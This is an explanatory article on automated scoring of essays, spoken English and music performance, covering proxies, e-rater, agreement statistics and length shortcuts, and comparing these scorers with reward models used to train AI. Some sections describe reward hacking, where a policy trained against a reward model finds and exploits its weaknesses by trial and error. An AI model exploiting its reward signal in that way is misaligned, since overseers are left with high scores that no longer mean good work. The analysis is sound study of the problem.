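# What automated scoring of essays, speech and music performance teaches about learned reward models

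## How automated scorers and learned reward models are built

Automated scoring uses computer programs to mark work that people would otherwise judge. Researchers began with student essays in the 1960s and later extended the method to spoken English and music performance. To build a scorer, developers collect work that expert raters (trained people whose marks serve as the standard) have already marked, then fit a program to match their marks as closely as possible.

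In a very similar way, AI developers now collect human judgments of AI systems' output, fit a program called a reward model to those judgments, and use its scores to train another AI model. Automated scorers and reward models both replace a human judge on questions that have no answer key, such as whether an essay is well organised or a story is worth reading. Test designers call the quality they want to measure the construct. A computer can rarely measure the construct directly, so the usefulness of its scores depends on what it measures instead.

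### Trins and proxes

Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, started Project Essay Grade in December 1964 and two years later coined the terms trin and prox. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes his definition of a trin as "the intrinsic variable of real interest to us", such as a student's diction. A prox is a feature a computer can count that tends to go along with the trin. Programs of the time couldn't tell whether a word suited its context, but they could find the share of words missing from a list of common ones, and students with better diction probably use more uncommon words. Perelman, an MIT critic of essay-scoring programs, prefers the more common terms construct and proxy, where a proxy is a measurable feature, such as length or word rarity, that stands in for part of the construct. He compares a proxy to a library in a private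 house. A visitor who sees three walls of books can reasonably guess that the owner is well read, but the guess may be wrong because decorators also buy books by the foot.

*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, a 1967 paper by Page, describes the working method in full. At least four teachers independently judged 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12 of an American high school. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and Page's group wrote programs to count 30 features that they guessed might go with the teachers' judgments. The group then used multiple regression, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted sum of these counts that best predicted the judgments.

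The best single predictors of the teachers' judgments were variation in word length (a correlation of .53), average word length (.51) and the number of common words (−.48). Essay length correlated at .32. Apostrophes had a slightly stronger negative correlation (−.23) than spelling errors (−.21). All 30 proxies together correlated with the judgments at .71. In a stricter check, Page derived weights from 138 essays and used them to score 138 others by different students. The correlations among the four teachers and the computer, which Page printed in a table titled "Which one is the computer?", ranged from .44 to .61.

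Critics had told Page that a machine might cope with mechanics but would fail at originality, so in 1966 the project had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same 30 counts predicted the pooled creativity ratings with a correlation of .71, about the same as for ideas (.72) and higher than for organisation (.62). The teachers agreed less about creativity than about any other trait. After Page corrected for that and for the number of predictors, the correlation for creativity was .78, equal to that for ideas and higher than that for mechanics (.69). Page concluded that the difficulty came from the human raters, not the program.

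That conclusion depends on the correction's assumption that all disagreement among teachers is error, but two teachers may also disagree about creativity because they value different things. Page also acknowledged that the program largely ignored order and sequence, so shuffling the sentences of an essay would have left most of the counts, and most of its predicted creativity, intact.

### How e-rater scores an essay

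Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE and TOEFL examinations, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features.

| Feature | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style (four features) | Faults of each type per word, on a logarithmic scale |
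| Organisation | Shortfall from a five-paragraph plan: an introduction, three main points with support, a conclusion |
| Development | Average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary | How common the essay's words are in general use |
| Word length | Average number of letters per word |
| Closest score level | The level, usually from 1 to 6, whose sample essays have the most similar wording |
| Match with the best essays | Similarity of wording to sample essays at the top level |

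A separate small program computes each feature. To find grammatical errors, for example, e-rater checks how often each pair of neighbouring words appears in a large body of edited text, and counts the pair as a probable error if it appears much less often than expected. The organisation feature depends on another program that labels each stretch of text as thesis, main point, support and so on, and a fourth main point does not raise the score.

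Attali and Burstein tried to make the measures fairly independent of essay length, which earlier scorers had depended on too much, but they did not fully succeed. Many essays have no errors of a given type, which makes the statistics awkward, so the program adds one to every error count before dividing by the number of words. A faultless 100-word essay therefore gets an error rate of 1 in 100, which is worse than the 1 in 400 given to a faultless 400-word essay.

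Scoring itself takes a few lines of arithmetic. The program standardises each feature (it subtracts the average and divides by the usual spread, so that all ten are on one scale), multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Each z is a standardised feature and each w is its weight. The weights normally come from a regression on human marks, as Page's did, although experts can set them by hand. Attali and Burstein found that one fixed set of weights worked about as well as weights tuned to each examination. Organisation and development generally carried the most weight. The two features that compare an essay's wording with other answers on the same topic, which were the closest e-rater came to measuring content, made up 15% of the total on average. The constants a and b rescale the scores to match the average and spread of a single human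 rater's scores, because regression alone bunches its predictions towards the middle.

Later versions of the engine changed the features more than the way they are combined. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists twelve features for the 2016 engine, including new measures of discourse coherence and use of source material, and a linear regression still combines them. *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna et al., 2025) lists features for an email-writing task in the form of TOEFL that ETS introduced in January 2026. Politeness is part of what that task measures, and the engine's proxies for it include modal verbs and hedge words.

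*e-rater® Scoring Engine*, ETS's public description of the program, states that e-rater cannot read. To catch essays that exploit this, ETS uses flags, called advisories, for essays that are off topic, repetitive, far too long or short, or copied from the question. In high-stakes exams, a flagged essay normally goes to a person. *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty* (Zhang, Chen and Ruan, 2016) found that some flags were more consistent than others at identifying responses that the machine and human raters would score differently. Cahill and colleagues added a flag for computer-generated nonsense, to which e-rater had been giving high scores, and they concede that developers "almost certainly will not think of everything".

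### Speech scorers, and scorers without hand-made features

Scoring speech takes an extra step because a program must first recover the words from a recording. *A three-stage approach to the automated scoring of spontaneous spoken responses* (Higgins, Xi and colleagues, 2011) describes the three stages of SpeechRater, the ETS program for spoken English. A filter removes answers that the program cannot score, a scoring model estimates the mark a person would give, and a final model combines a candidate's marks across questions. The kinds of features used have changed little since then. For the interview task in the current TOEFL, Manna et al. list speaking rate, pauses, hesitations and the length of runs without a pause as measures of fluency, and pronunciation and rhythm as measures of intelligibility. The remaining features cover vocabulary, grammar and connecting words.

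Not every speech scorer depends on a list like this. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, set out three designs:

- A feature-based scorer computes hand-made measures from the recording and its transcript, and a fairly simple model turns them into a mark.
- A text-based scorer takes the transcript, which speech-recognition software produces, and passes it to a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text.
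- An audio-based scorer takes the sound wave itself and passes it to a network that has learned from recorded speech.

All three designs can be trained with the same criterion. If y is the examiner's mark for an answer and ŷ is the program's, developers adjust the program to minimize the average of (y − ŷ)². In the text-based and audio-based designs, the network learns its own proxies instead of using ones that developers chose. These learned proxies may capture qualities that are hard to write a formula for, such as coherence, but they are much harder to inspect.

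Trained scorers can still follow proxies that their developers did not choose. Gao and colleagues trained text-based and audio-based scorers on spoken answers from learners of English, then checked how closely the marks followed simple quantities that neither network had received as a separate input. The number of words spoken correlated at .66 with examiners' marks and at .87 with the text-based scorer's marks. Speaking time correlated at .45 with examiners' marks and at .71 with the audio-based scorer's. Length is a reasonable sign of fluency, and examiners' marks rise with it, but the trained scorers' marks follow it more closely. Gao and colleagues call a proxy a shortcut when a scorer's marks follow it much more closely than human marks do.

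### Quadratic weighted kappa

Developers check a finished scorer on work that played no part in fitting it, by measuring agreement: how closely its marks match those of expert raters. Correlation is the simplest measure, but it ignores any constant difference in severity. For marks on a fixed scale, researchers often report quadratic weighted kappa instead. It compares the disagreement between two sets of marks with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

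kappa = 1 − (average squared difference on the same essay) / (average squared difference over all possible pairings of the two sets of marks)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose an expert and three scorers mark the same four essays.

| | Expert | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Essay 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
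| Essay 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Essay 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Correlation with expert | | 0.89 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Scorer A misses two essays by one point each, so its average squared difference is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Pairing each of the expert's marks with each of scorer A's gives sixteen pairs with an average squared difference of 1.5, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67. Scorer B matches the expert on three of the four essays but still has a lower kappa, because it misses the fourth by two points and squaring makes that count four times as much as a one-point miss. Scorer C marks every essay one point too high, which lowers kappa to 0.71 but doesn't affect correlation.

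### Reward models

Developers build reward models from comparisons more often than from marks. An AI model produces two outputs for the same prompt, such as two short stories, and a person picks the better one. Choosing between two stories is usually easier than marking stories out of ten consistently from one day to the next. After collecting many such choices, developers alter a language model so that it returns a single number, the reward r, for any output.

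To connect rewards with choices they normally use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long before anyone applied it to AI. The Bradley–Terry model makes the probability that a person prefers output A to output B depend on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With equal rewards the probability is 50%. A gap of one point makes it 73%, and a gap of three points makes it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With a gap of one point, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the story with the higher reward and 1.31 if they chose the other. In the second case, training pushes the two rewards towards each other, and eventually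 the chosen story has the higher reward.

The formula uses only the gaps between rewards, so adding five to every reward changes nothing, and a reward has no fixed meaning, unlike a 4 on an examination board's scale. The formula also doesn't distinguish differences of taste from careless judgments. If three people in four prefer story A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1 points, whether the fourth person was careless or likes another kind of story. Page's correction for unreliable teachers treated disagreement in much the same way.

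The reward model then becomes the examiner. The AI model in training, known as the policy, produces outputs for a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In the common form of the method the algorithm tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the output, π(y|x) the probability that the policy produces that output and π₀(y|x) the probability that it would have done so before this training began. The subtracted term penalises the policy for drifting away from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it partly because of over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher reward still means better work.

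### Language-model judges and rubric rewards

Developers can also skip fitting a model to human ratings and use a language-model judge, a general-purpose language model that receives a piece of work with instructions, often a marking scheme, and returns a rating or picks the better of two pieces. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) places such judges at the least transparent end of a range that begins with hand-made features, and notes that they have no explicit connection to human ratings unless someone trains them on those ratings. A judge's ratings may still agree closely with human ones even without that training. Gao and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, rate transcripts with no training on examiners' marks. Its ratings correlated with those marks at .755,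 against .758 for their trained text-based scorer, and correlated less with word count, at .73 against .87. The researchers suggest that a model with no training on the task has had no chance to learn the task's shortcuts.

To build a rubric reward, someone writes a list of weighted criteria. A program, usually a language-model judge, checks the output against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the output meets. For example, a rubric for a sonnet might give a weight of 1 to having fourteen lines and 3 to a closing couplet that changes the sense of what came before. A thirteen-line poem with such a couplet would earn 3/4. This formula resembles e-rater's weighted sum with expert-chosen weights, except that a criterion can cover a quality nobody knows how to count.

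### From the sample to new work

Essay scorers and reward models both learn from a sample of human judgments. In that sample, the proxies usually correlate with the skill being measured. Students who wrote longer essays with more varied words, for example, were generally better writers. Developers then use the program to score new work by people who want high marks. Most candidates try to do the task well, but some learn which features raise the score and supply those. The same pressure applies to a policy trained against a reward model, even if the policy has no desires, because training makes whatever raised the reward more frequent. Prompted judges fit this description less closely because they learned about good writing in general, not from marks on the task at hand, but training a policy against one still reinforces whatever raises its scores.

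A policy gets far more practice than an examination candidate, who sits the test a few times and sees only a total score. The policy receives a score for each of a very large number of attempts, so it can find by trial and error a weakness that a student would have to guess at or pay a coach to explain. Developers of either kind of scorer can respond by collecting new human judgments. For TOEFL, Manna et al. report that human raters score the responses on which the engine has low confidence and regularly review a random sample of the others, and that ETS uses the sample to update its models.

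## How closely essay and speech scorers agree with expert raters

To decide whether a program agrees with expert raters closely enough to mark on its own, many testing organisations use guidelines that David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of ETS published in 2012, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*:

- Program and human marks should have a quadratic weighted kappa, and a correlation, of at least 0.70.
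- That agreement should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The program's average mark should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out marks are).
- Within any group of candidates, such as speakers of one language, the limit is 0.10 standard deviations.

The first guideline isn't very demanding. A correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variation in human marks unexplained, since 0.70 squared is 0.49.

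### The 2012 comparison of commercial scorers

The best-known test of essay scorers is the Automated Student Assessment Prize, which the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation sponsored in 2012. Nine testing companies, including ETS and Pearson, took part. Pupils in six American states had written the 22,029 essays, in eight sets, for state examinations, and human raters had already marked them. The companies could train their programs on 60% of the essays, and the study compared program and human marks on 4,343 others. A parallel contest was open to software developers.

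Mark Shermis, then dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner presented the companies' results in April 2012, and the press reported that computers could mark essays as well as people. In a 2014 article on both contests, *State-of-the-Art Automated Essay Scoring*, Shermis reported that the programs performed well on five of seven measures and came close to human raters on the other two.

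Perelman (2024) disputes this reading of the data in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, which first appeared in 2013. The table gives the kappas and shows how the states set each official mark. The human column compares two raters with each other, whereas the program columns compare each program with the official mark.

| Essay set | Official mark | Two human raters | Median program | Range of nine programs |
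|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of two raters' marks | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.82 |
| 2, content and style | First rater's mark | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.74 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | First rater's mark | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.69 |
| 3 | Higher of two marks | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.75 |
| 4 | Higher of two marks | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.81 |
| 5 | Higher of two marks | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.82 |
| 6 | Higher of two marks | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65–0.81 |
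| 7 | Sum of two raters' marks | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.84 |
| 8 | Sum, with a third rater for some essays | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |

In five of the nine rows, the median program has a higher kappa than the two human raters. Perelman's main objection is that the two columns measure different things. In sets 3 to 6, the official mark was the higher of the two raters' marks, so a program could raise its kappa by rounding up whenever an essay fell between two levels. The human raters were trying to give the right mark, so they did not have this advantage. Official marks in those sets averaged 0.12 to 0.18 points above the raters' own, on scales of only three or four points.

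Perelman also doubts that most of the sets measured writing at all. Sets 3 to 6 asked about a reading passage, and their marking schemes rewarded understanding of it. In five of the eight sets, the average answer was under 175 words. The organisers had removed all paragraph breaks, so no program could take paragraphing into account.

Only set 2 allows a direct comparison, because agreement with the first rater was measured for both the second rater and the programs. All nine programs had lower kappas than the second rater for both marks. Across the whole study, 28 of the programs' 81 kappas fell below 0.70, compared with one of the nine human kappas.

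Sets 1, 7 and 8 need a different correction. A sum of two raters' marks is steadier than either mark alone, and therefore easier to match. If two raters correlate at h, a third rater of the same quality should correlate with the sum of their marks at

h × √(2 / (1 + h))

For these three sets, that gives expected correlations of 0.78, 0.78 and 0.68, and the median program's were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. A typical program therefore did about as well as a third human rater would have. This is less impressive than the uncorrected figures, but it doesn't support Perelman's suggestion that the human raters were more reliable.

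Perelman also pointed out that the paper reported no tests of statistical significance. Shermis told a reporter in 2013 that major vendors had made the omission a condition of taking part. The 2014 article kept a narrower version of the main conclusion, stating that programs can consistently reproduce the official marks but that using them in high-stakes examinations would need additional validity studies. There is a reasonable case for using official marks as the target, since pupils receive those marks and a state would want a program to reproduce them, but a program can do so without assessing writing any better than the raters do.

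### Pearson's figures for speaking and writing

Pearson uses automated scorers in its Test of English Academic, which people take to apply for university places and visas. The company reports that their marks correlate with human marks at 0.96 for speaking and 0.88 for writing. These correlations are much higher than most of the figures above, partly because they are for a candidate's overall score rather than a single answer.

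Adding up marks from several answers removes much of the random error. Suppose that program and human marks for one answer correlate at 0.70, and that the errors in both are equally large and vary independently from answer to answer. For totals over k answers the correlation becomes

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30/k)

With ten answers it is 0.96, so a figure like Pearson's is compatible with ordinary agreement on each answer. Totals are sensible to report because they are what a university sees, but they are less useful for finding a scorer's weaknesses. If a program overvalues fast speech, for instance, it will do so in all ten answers, and the error will not average out. The error also won't lower the correlation much if the fastest speakers are generally the best.

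### Language models as markers of student essays

The programs in the 2012 comparison were trained on human marks for the same questions. Researchers have since tested language models that receive only an essay and some instructions, and their agreement with human raters has varied much more. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025, in which kappas ranged from 0.00 to 0.97.

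University coursework has proved difficult for these models. The largest recent test, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), used 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the sample, then had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mark every assignment. The highest kappa between model and human marks was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no single model did best at all three.

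OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the same project's report for universities, translates these results into degree classes. A weighted average of the three models' marks put 63% of Cambridge assignments in the same class as the human marker did, but only 35% of those at Manchester Metropolitan. Averaging helped little because the models made similar mistakes. Every pair of models had a kappa above 0.74, which was higher than their agreement with the human markers. All three marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low. Some versions of the instructions warned against this, but the problem remained even with the best versions.

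In August 2026, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues reported in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* that ChatGPT generally marks university essays higher than people do. They had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays, each of which one academic had marked on seven criteria. They tried four methods. The first used only the essay and the marking scheme. The second did the same but put all the essays through a single chat. The other two added examples of human marks, one with the markers' comments and one without.

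The human average was 66.1 out of 100. ChatGPT's average was significantly higher in six of the eight combinations, by between about 2 and 7.3 marks. Another combination showed no significant difference, and in the last, the newer version was given only the essay and marking scheme and averaged 3.6 marks lower. ChatGPT's marks were highest in the single chat, but the researchers could not establish why.

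The differences on individual essays were larger than these averages suggest. ChatGPT's overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. The 40-mark gap reported in the press was on one criterion, organisation. ChatGPT also barely separated good essays from bad ones. According to the researchers' statistical model, an essay that a person marked at 50 would get about 66 from ChatGPT, and one that a person marked at 80 would get about 67.

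Errors in the human marks must explain some of this. An essay marked 80 probably had some luck with its marker, and a second person would probably mark it a little lower. But this effect is too small to explain the whole gap. If 60% of the variation in human marks reflected real differences in quality, a perfectly accurate marker's scores would still rise by about 0.6 for each extra human mark, compared with the 0.038 that Kay and colleagues estimated.

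In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), five models marked 67 Italian essays from a psychology course, and their agreement with the human marks was too low to be statistically significant. Wut, Chan and Wong (2026), by contrast, found only small differences between AI marks and an educator's on 126 business assignments. But their test compared average marks, and Kay and colleagues' results show that averages can be similar despite large errors on individual essays.

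### How much of the agreement comes from length

Page found a modest correlation between essay length and teachers' judgments in the 1960s. The correlation is much stronger in more recent school essays. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 22 language models on essays from ASAP 2.0. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) recommends this newer collection because scorers have little room left to improve on the 2012 data. The essays are arguments by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, marked from 1 to 6. Eighteen of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and marked 1,000 essays each. The other four, from Anthropic, marked only the first 50.

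For comparison, the researchers built a scorer that only counted words. They used 100 essays with human marks to set the word counts needed for a 2, a 3 and so on, then applied those boundaries to the remaining essays.

| Scorer | Kappa with human marks |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 0.604 |
| Average of the three best open-weight models, with boundaries from 100 essays | 0.621 |
| Word count alone, with boundaries from 100 essays | 0.688 |
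| Two human raters | 0.745 |
| Best Anthropic model (50 essays only) | 0.748 |
| Word count and the three models together, with boundaries from 100 essays | 0.758 |
| Models trained on human marks for this collection | 0.78–0.80 |

Word count did better than every open-weight model, and better than three of them combined and adjusted with the same 100 essays. It missed the first of the 2012 guidelines by 0.012 and met the second comfortably, since its agreement with human raters was 0.057 below the agreement between two human raters. Word count therefore came very close to the accepted standard, even though it cannot distinguish an essay from any other text of the same length.

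Perelman had made a similar argument about the 2012 data in a 2014 article, *When "the State of the Art" Is Counting Words*, where he said the commercial programs greatly overvalued length. ASAP 2.0 shows that a program can reach a respectable kappa by relying on length, but not that every program with a respectable kappa has done so. The language models' marks correlated less with length than the human marks did, with a rank correlation of 0.42 for the median model and 0.73 for the human raters. After Rangel and Davalos removed the effect of length, the models' marks still correlated with the human marks at 0.36, so they also reflected something else that raters cared about. Publishing a word-count score next to any kappa would let readers see how much the scorer adds.

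The British psychology assignments gave the opposite result. OpRaise found that language models gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with more varied vocabulary, while human marks had almost no relationship with either. The most likely explanation is that human marking differs more between the two settings than the models' marking does. Schoolchildren who write more in an examination usually have more to say, but university assignments often have a word limit, and a longer one is not obviously better. A scorer that gives length the same moderate weight everywhere will undervalue it in school examinations and overvalue it in university assignments. How closely a scorer agrees with human raters on one examination is therefore poor evidence of how closely it will agree with them on another.

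A good overall kappa also doesn't show that a scorer applies each part of a marking scheme. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined 25 small language models marking 75 answers from a Taiwanese English test. The researchers made worse versions of good answers, each spoiled on a single criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary. They compared each model's internal activity on the good and spoiled versions to find a pattern associated with each criterion, then artificially strengthened these patterns to see the effect on the mark.

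Strengthening the grammar pattern helped an answer with spoiled grammar only slightly more than strengthening the vocabulary pattern did, by about 2% of the total effect. The difference should have been much larger if the model judged grammar separately. It was no clearer in the seven models that agreed best with human raters. These models lacked the further training that commercial models receive, so the result may not extend to commercial models. Human raters can similarly let a general impression of an answer influence all the separate marks.

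### Good-faith samples

Nearly all the writers in these studies were writing for human readers. The pupils in the 2012 comparison took ordinary state examinations that human raters marked, and the psychology students submitted their work to lecturers. They had no reason to pad their essays or fill them with rare words to raise a program's score.

Once candidates know that a program will mark them, some may tailor their answers to it. In Pearson's test, for example, some candidates have recited templates, which are memorised answers with gaps for words from the question. The kappa from the original sample does not reveal this behaviour because the sample contains few essays tailored to the program.

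A common test of new reward models has the same weakness. Developers measure how often the reward model predicts human choices in comparisons it has not seen, but the outputs being compared usually come from an AI model that has not yet been trained against that reward model. High accuracy on this test is therefore weak evidence that the reward model will correctly judge the outputs the AI model produces later in training.

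ETS researchers accept that agreement is only part of the evidence. Casabianca and colleagues recommend that experts also review answers at every score level, including unusual ones, and that developers check whether a program's marks correlate as expected with candidates' results on other parts of the test. For language models, they also recommend checking that the same answer gets the same mark on different days. These checks can expose weaknesses that agreement misses. But experts who reviewed only honest answers would still learn little about how the program scores answers written to trick it.

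### Errors in the human marks

Human raters disagree with each other, which limits how closely any program can match them. If two raters' scores correlate at h and their errors are independent, even a program that always gave the average score of a very large panel would correlate with a single rater at only √h. Corsi and colleagues cite published correlations between British university markers of 0.47 to 0.93, which put this limit between 0.69 and 0.96. At 0.69, such a program would fail the 2012 guidelines.

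This makes the low figures for university essays hard to interpret. Each assignment in the British psychology study had only one official mark, so nobody can say how much of the disagreement at Manchester Metropolitan came from the models rather than the markers. All three models seemed to pull marks towards the middle, but that doesn't show that the models were at fault. The researchers compared all three with the same human mark, so a random error in that mark makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

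Noise in human marks can also explain why a program agrees with raters better than they agree with each other, as the combination of word count and three models did on ASAP 2.0. A program fitted to many people's marks learns what those people have in common and ignores their individual errors, so it can predict the next rater's mark better than another rater would. But it also learns any bias the raters share, such as giving long essays too much credit. Casabianca and colleagues recommend statistics that correct for random errors in human marks, but these cannot detect an error that all the raters make.

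### Differences between groups of candidates

Agreement across a whole sample can hide large errors for some of the people in it. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared e-rater with human raters on the GRE and TOEFL, separately for men and women, for American ethnic groups and for candidates from different countries. The two sets of scores were very similar for most groups.

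The largest exception was for candidates from mainland China. On the GRE issue task, in which candidates argue for a position on a general statement, e-rater's average mark for this group was 0.60 standard deviations above the human raters' average, six times the limit that Williamson, Xi and Breyer set for a group. E-rater gave African American candidates lower marks than human raters did.

Bridgeman and colleagues suggest that memorised text may explain the Chinese result. This is plausible because a passage learned by heart is likely to be long, grammatical and conventionally organised, all of which raise e-rater's marks. A human rater may give it less credit after noticing that it has little to do with the question, or recognising it from dozens of other essays. Memorised text can't explain the African American result, since it would push e-rater's marks up. That result must come from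 some other difference between what e-rater measures and what raters value.

A gap of this size would hardly show in the overall figures, so finding it requires a separate check on the affected group. Suppose a program correlates with human raters at 0.80, then starts to overmark one candidate in twenty by 0.60 standard deviations. If those candidates are otherwise typical, the overall correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.79 and the average mark rises by 0.03 standard deviations, well within the guidelines.

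ETS kept these gaps from doing much harm to candidates by using e-rater on the GRE only to check human marks. If the program and the first rater differed by more than a set amount, another person marked the essay. Programs that mark alone lack this check, so developers of newer scorers still test for group differences. Kwako and Ormerod (2024) did so in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, using a language model trained on American school essays. Corsi and colleagues, citing that study and a later one, note that models can often infer a writer's gender, race or first language from the essay alone, and that bias is strongest when the inference is correct. Removing names and personal details from essays therefore does not ensure that a scorer treats all groups alike.

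## Scoring music performance and creativity tests

When a musician plays from sheet music, an automated scorer can check part of the performance against the written notes. Phrasing, tone and changes of loudness are largely up to the player. *Quantitative analysis of piano performance proficiency focusing on difference between hands* notes that beyond accuracy of pitch and rhythm there is no explicit indicator of good playing, and a performance can have every note right and still be dull. Researchers can therefore compare how well scorers predict judgments of correctness with how well they predict judgments of other qualities. Essays have no equivalent list of right answers, so correctness is much harder to separate from those other qualities.

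### Aligning a recording with the sheet music

Huang, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *Score-informed Networks for Music Performance Assessment*, describe the usual first steps for wind instruments. A program estimates the pitch of the recording about 170 times a second and converts each frequency f to a scale on which one semitone equals 1:

m = 69 + 12 × log₂(f / 440)

Orchestras tune to an A at 440 cycles per second, which is 69 on the MIDI pitch scale. A player who produces 446 cycles per second instead is at 69.23, about a quarter of a semitone sharp.

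The program then has to work out which written note the player had reached at each moment, since players hesitate and change speed. The standard method is dynamic time warping. The program fills a grid with the differences between the pitch at every moment i of the recording and the written pitch at every moment j of the sheet music. It then looks for the path across the grid, moving only forwards, with the smallest total difference:

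D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min( D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) )

Here d is the difference in one cell, and D is the smallest total difference along any path to that cell. The differences along the finished path are the pitch errors. Timing errors appear as bends in the path, because a steady tempo gives a straight line.

Older scorers compute hand-made measures of these errors and fit a regression to expert ratings, as Page did with essays. The survey *Music Performance Analysis* (2019) describes a move towards neural networks that learn their own measures from the sound. As in speech scoring, learned measures are harder to interpret than hand-made ones, which Gururani et al. (2018) also point out.

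### Student band auditions

Much of this research uses recordings from the Florida All-State auditions, in which school students compete for places in bands. Students who play the same instrument in the same year perform the same exercise, and an expert rates each performance for musicality, note accuracy, rhythmic accuracy and tone quality. In 2018 researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology trained three neural networks on saxophone, clarinet and flute auditions from 2013 to 2015 and compared them with a scorer that used 92 hand-made measures. None of these programs had the sheet music. The table shows correlations with the expert ratings.

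| Criterion | Grades 11–12, hand-made measures | Grades 11–12, best network | Grades 7–8, hand-made measures | Grades 7–8, best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicality | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Note accuracy | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Rhythmic accuracy | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Tone quality | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

Musicality is the vaguest of the four criteria, yet the networks predicted it at least as well as any other. The researchers took this as a sign that networks can learn abstract qualities.

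The network may have predicted the older students' musicality ratings largely from note accuracy. The experts' ratings for the two correlated at 0.75, so a program that reproduced the note-accuracy ratings perfectly, and measured nothing else, would have predicted musicality about as well as the best network did. Among the younger students that correlation was only 0.60, so the network's 0.72 must reflect something more. Part of the difference may come from pauses. In a few recordings that the researchers examined, the network's musicality rating was more sensitive to silences in the poorly rated performances than in the well rated ones. Unwanted breaks spoil a performance, but a player can avoid them all without playing musically. Page's word counts similarly predicted teachers' creativity ratings by measuring things that good writers also tended to do.

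The networks also transferred badly from one age group to the other. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a scorer accounts for, and it falls below zero when the scorer does worse than giving everyone the average rating. The musicality network trained on younger students had an R² of 0.19 on the older ones, and the reverse test gave −0.11. For note and rhythmic accuracy, the average was −0.77. Without the sheet music, these networks could not check notes directly and had to learn what inaccurate playing of particular pieces sounded like. That would explain why accuracy transferred worse than musicality, even though a wrong note is wrong at any age.

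Huang and colleagues then gave networks the sheet music as well as the performance. They used 5,603 performances from 2013 to 2018, each again rated by one expert. Networks with the sheet music generally did better than one without it, and the gain was larger for the older students, who played longer and harder pieces. The best design converted the performance and the sheet music into two lists of numbers and based the rating on how similar the lists were. A scorer like this rates playing by how closely it matches the sheet music, although training can teach it not to penalize departures that experts like.

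The researchers dropped tone quality from the test because their programs used only pitch over time, which carries no information about tone. They also ignored loudness, partly because sheet music rarely specifies it exactly. Their networks therefore predicted musicality without any direct measure of tone or loudness, two of the main things a player can vary.

Only one expert rated each performance, as with the British psychology assignments, so we can't tell whether the best networks are already at the highest achievable correlation or well short of it. If two experts' ratings would have correlated at 0.55, for example, no program could be expected to do better than a correlation of √0.55, or 0.74.

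### Piano playing and expression

Piano researchers have tried to measure expression more directly. PercePiano, a dataset released in 2024, has ratings of 1,202 eight-bar piano segments on 19 qualities, including timing, pedalling, brightness of tone, drama and imagination. Dhiman (2026), in *Audio Foundation Models Outperform Symbolic Representations for Piano Performance Evaluation*, says an average of 53 crowdworkers rated each segment, but *Profy* (2026), a paper on software for piano practice, describes them as expert ratings.

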